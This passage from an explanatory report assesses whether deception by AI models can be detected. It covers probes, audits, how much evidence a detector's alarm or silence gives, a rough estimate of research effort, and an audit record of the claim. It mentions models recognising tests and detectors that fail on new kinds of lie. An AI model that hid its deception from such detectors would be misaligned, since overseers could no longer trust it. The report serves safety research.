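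Nanda's essay is about high reliability, which he loosely puts at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks imperfect detectors are worth having as part of a collection of safeguards, and he later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish a strong hope from a weak one. The strong hope is to be able to say with at least 95% probability that, for example, a model doesn't have a certain goal, which they consider far out of reach for current methods. They find it plausible that a detector could add something to other evidence, which is the weak hope.

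A detector may be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to deception specifically, provided that someone investigates its alarms. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, since the model may be honest, the auditor may have questioned it in the wrong setting, or the detector may not work on this kind of deception. Developers can therefore use today's detectors to find problems, but not to certify that a model has none.

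### How much work has gone into it

Nobody seems to have counted the people working on AI lie detection. Wiblin mentions hundreds of interpretability researchers, but only some of them study deception. If the number of full-time detection researchers grew steadily from 10 in 2021 to 80 in 2026 (both figures are guesses), the total would be a little over 200 person-years, about 60% of it since the start of 2025. Many of these researchers are also counted in the interpretability estimate.

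Methods for detecting deception include probes, follow-up questions, reading a model's written reasoning and full audits, though a large share of the published work is on probes. Basic questions are still open. The AI Security Institute, which lists lie detection among the research areas of its Alignment Project, asks whether there are universal mechanisms that a model must use whenever it deceives. If there are, a detector might carry over to kinds of deception that nobody has seen yet. If every kind of lie works differently inside the model, researchers may have to find an example of each one before they can detect it.

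### Audit record

- Exact claim: nobody can detect deception by an AI that is capable enough to hide it. In the strong form, no method can establish with near certainty that a model isn't deceiving people. In the weaker form, no method detects deception well enough to be useful.
- Support: the lack of confirmed examples of strategic deception, the ability of models to recognise tests, and detectors that respond to wording or fail on new kinds of lie. A theorem shows that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest model, but it doesn't cover methods that look inside or that accept less than certainty.
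- Dedicated effort: perhaps 200 person-years since 2021, a rough guess, more than half of it in the past two years.
- Present status: the strong form is true of current methods and unproved for future ones. The weaker form is false for instructed lies and for several models with deliberately planted goals. For strategic deception that a model develops by itself, it remains untested, because nobody has a confirmed case to test a detector on.
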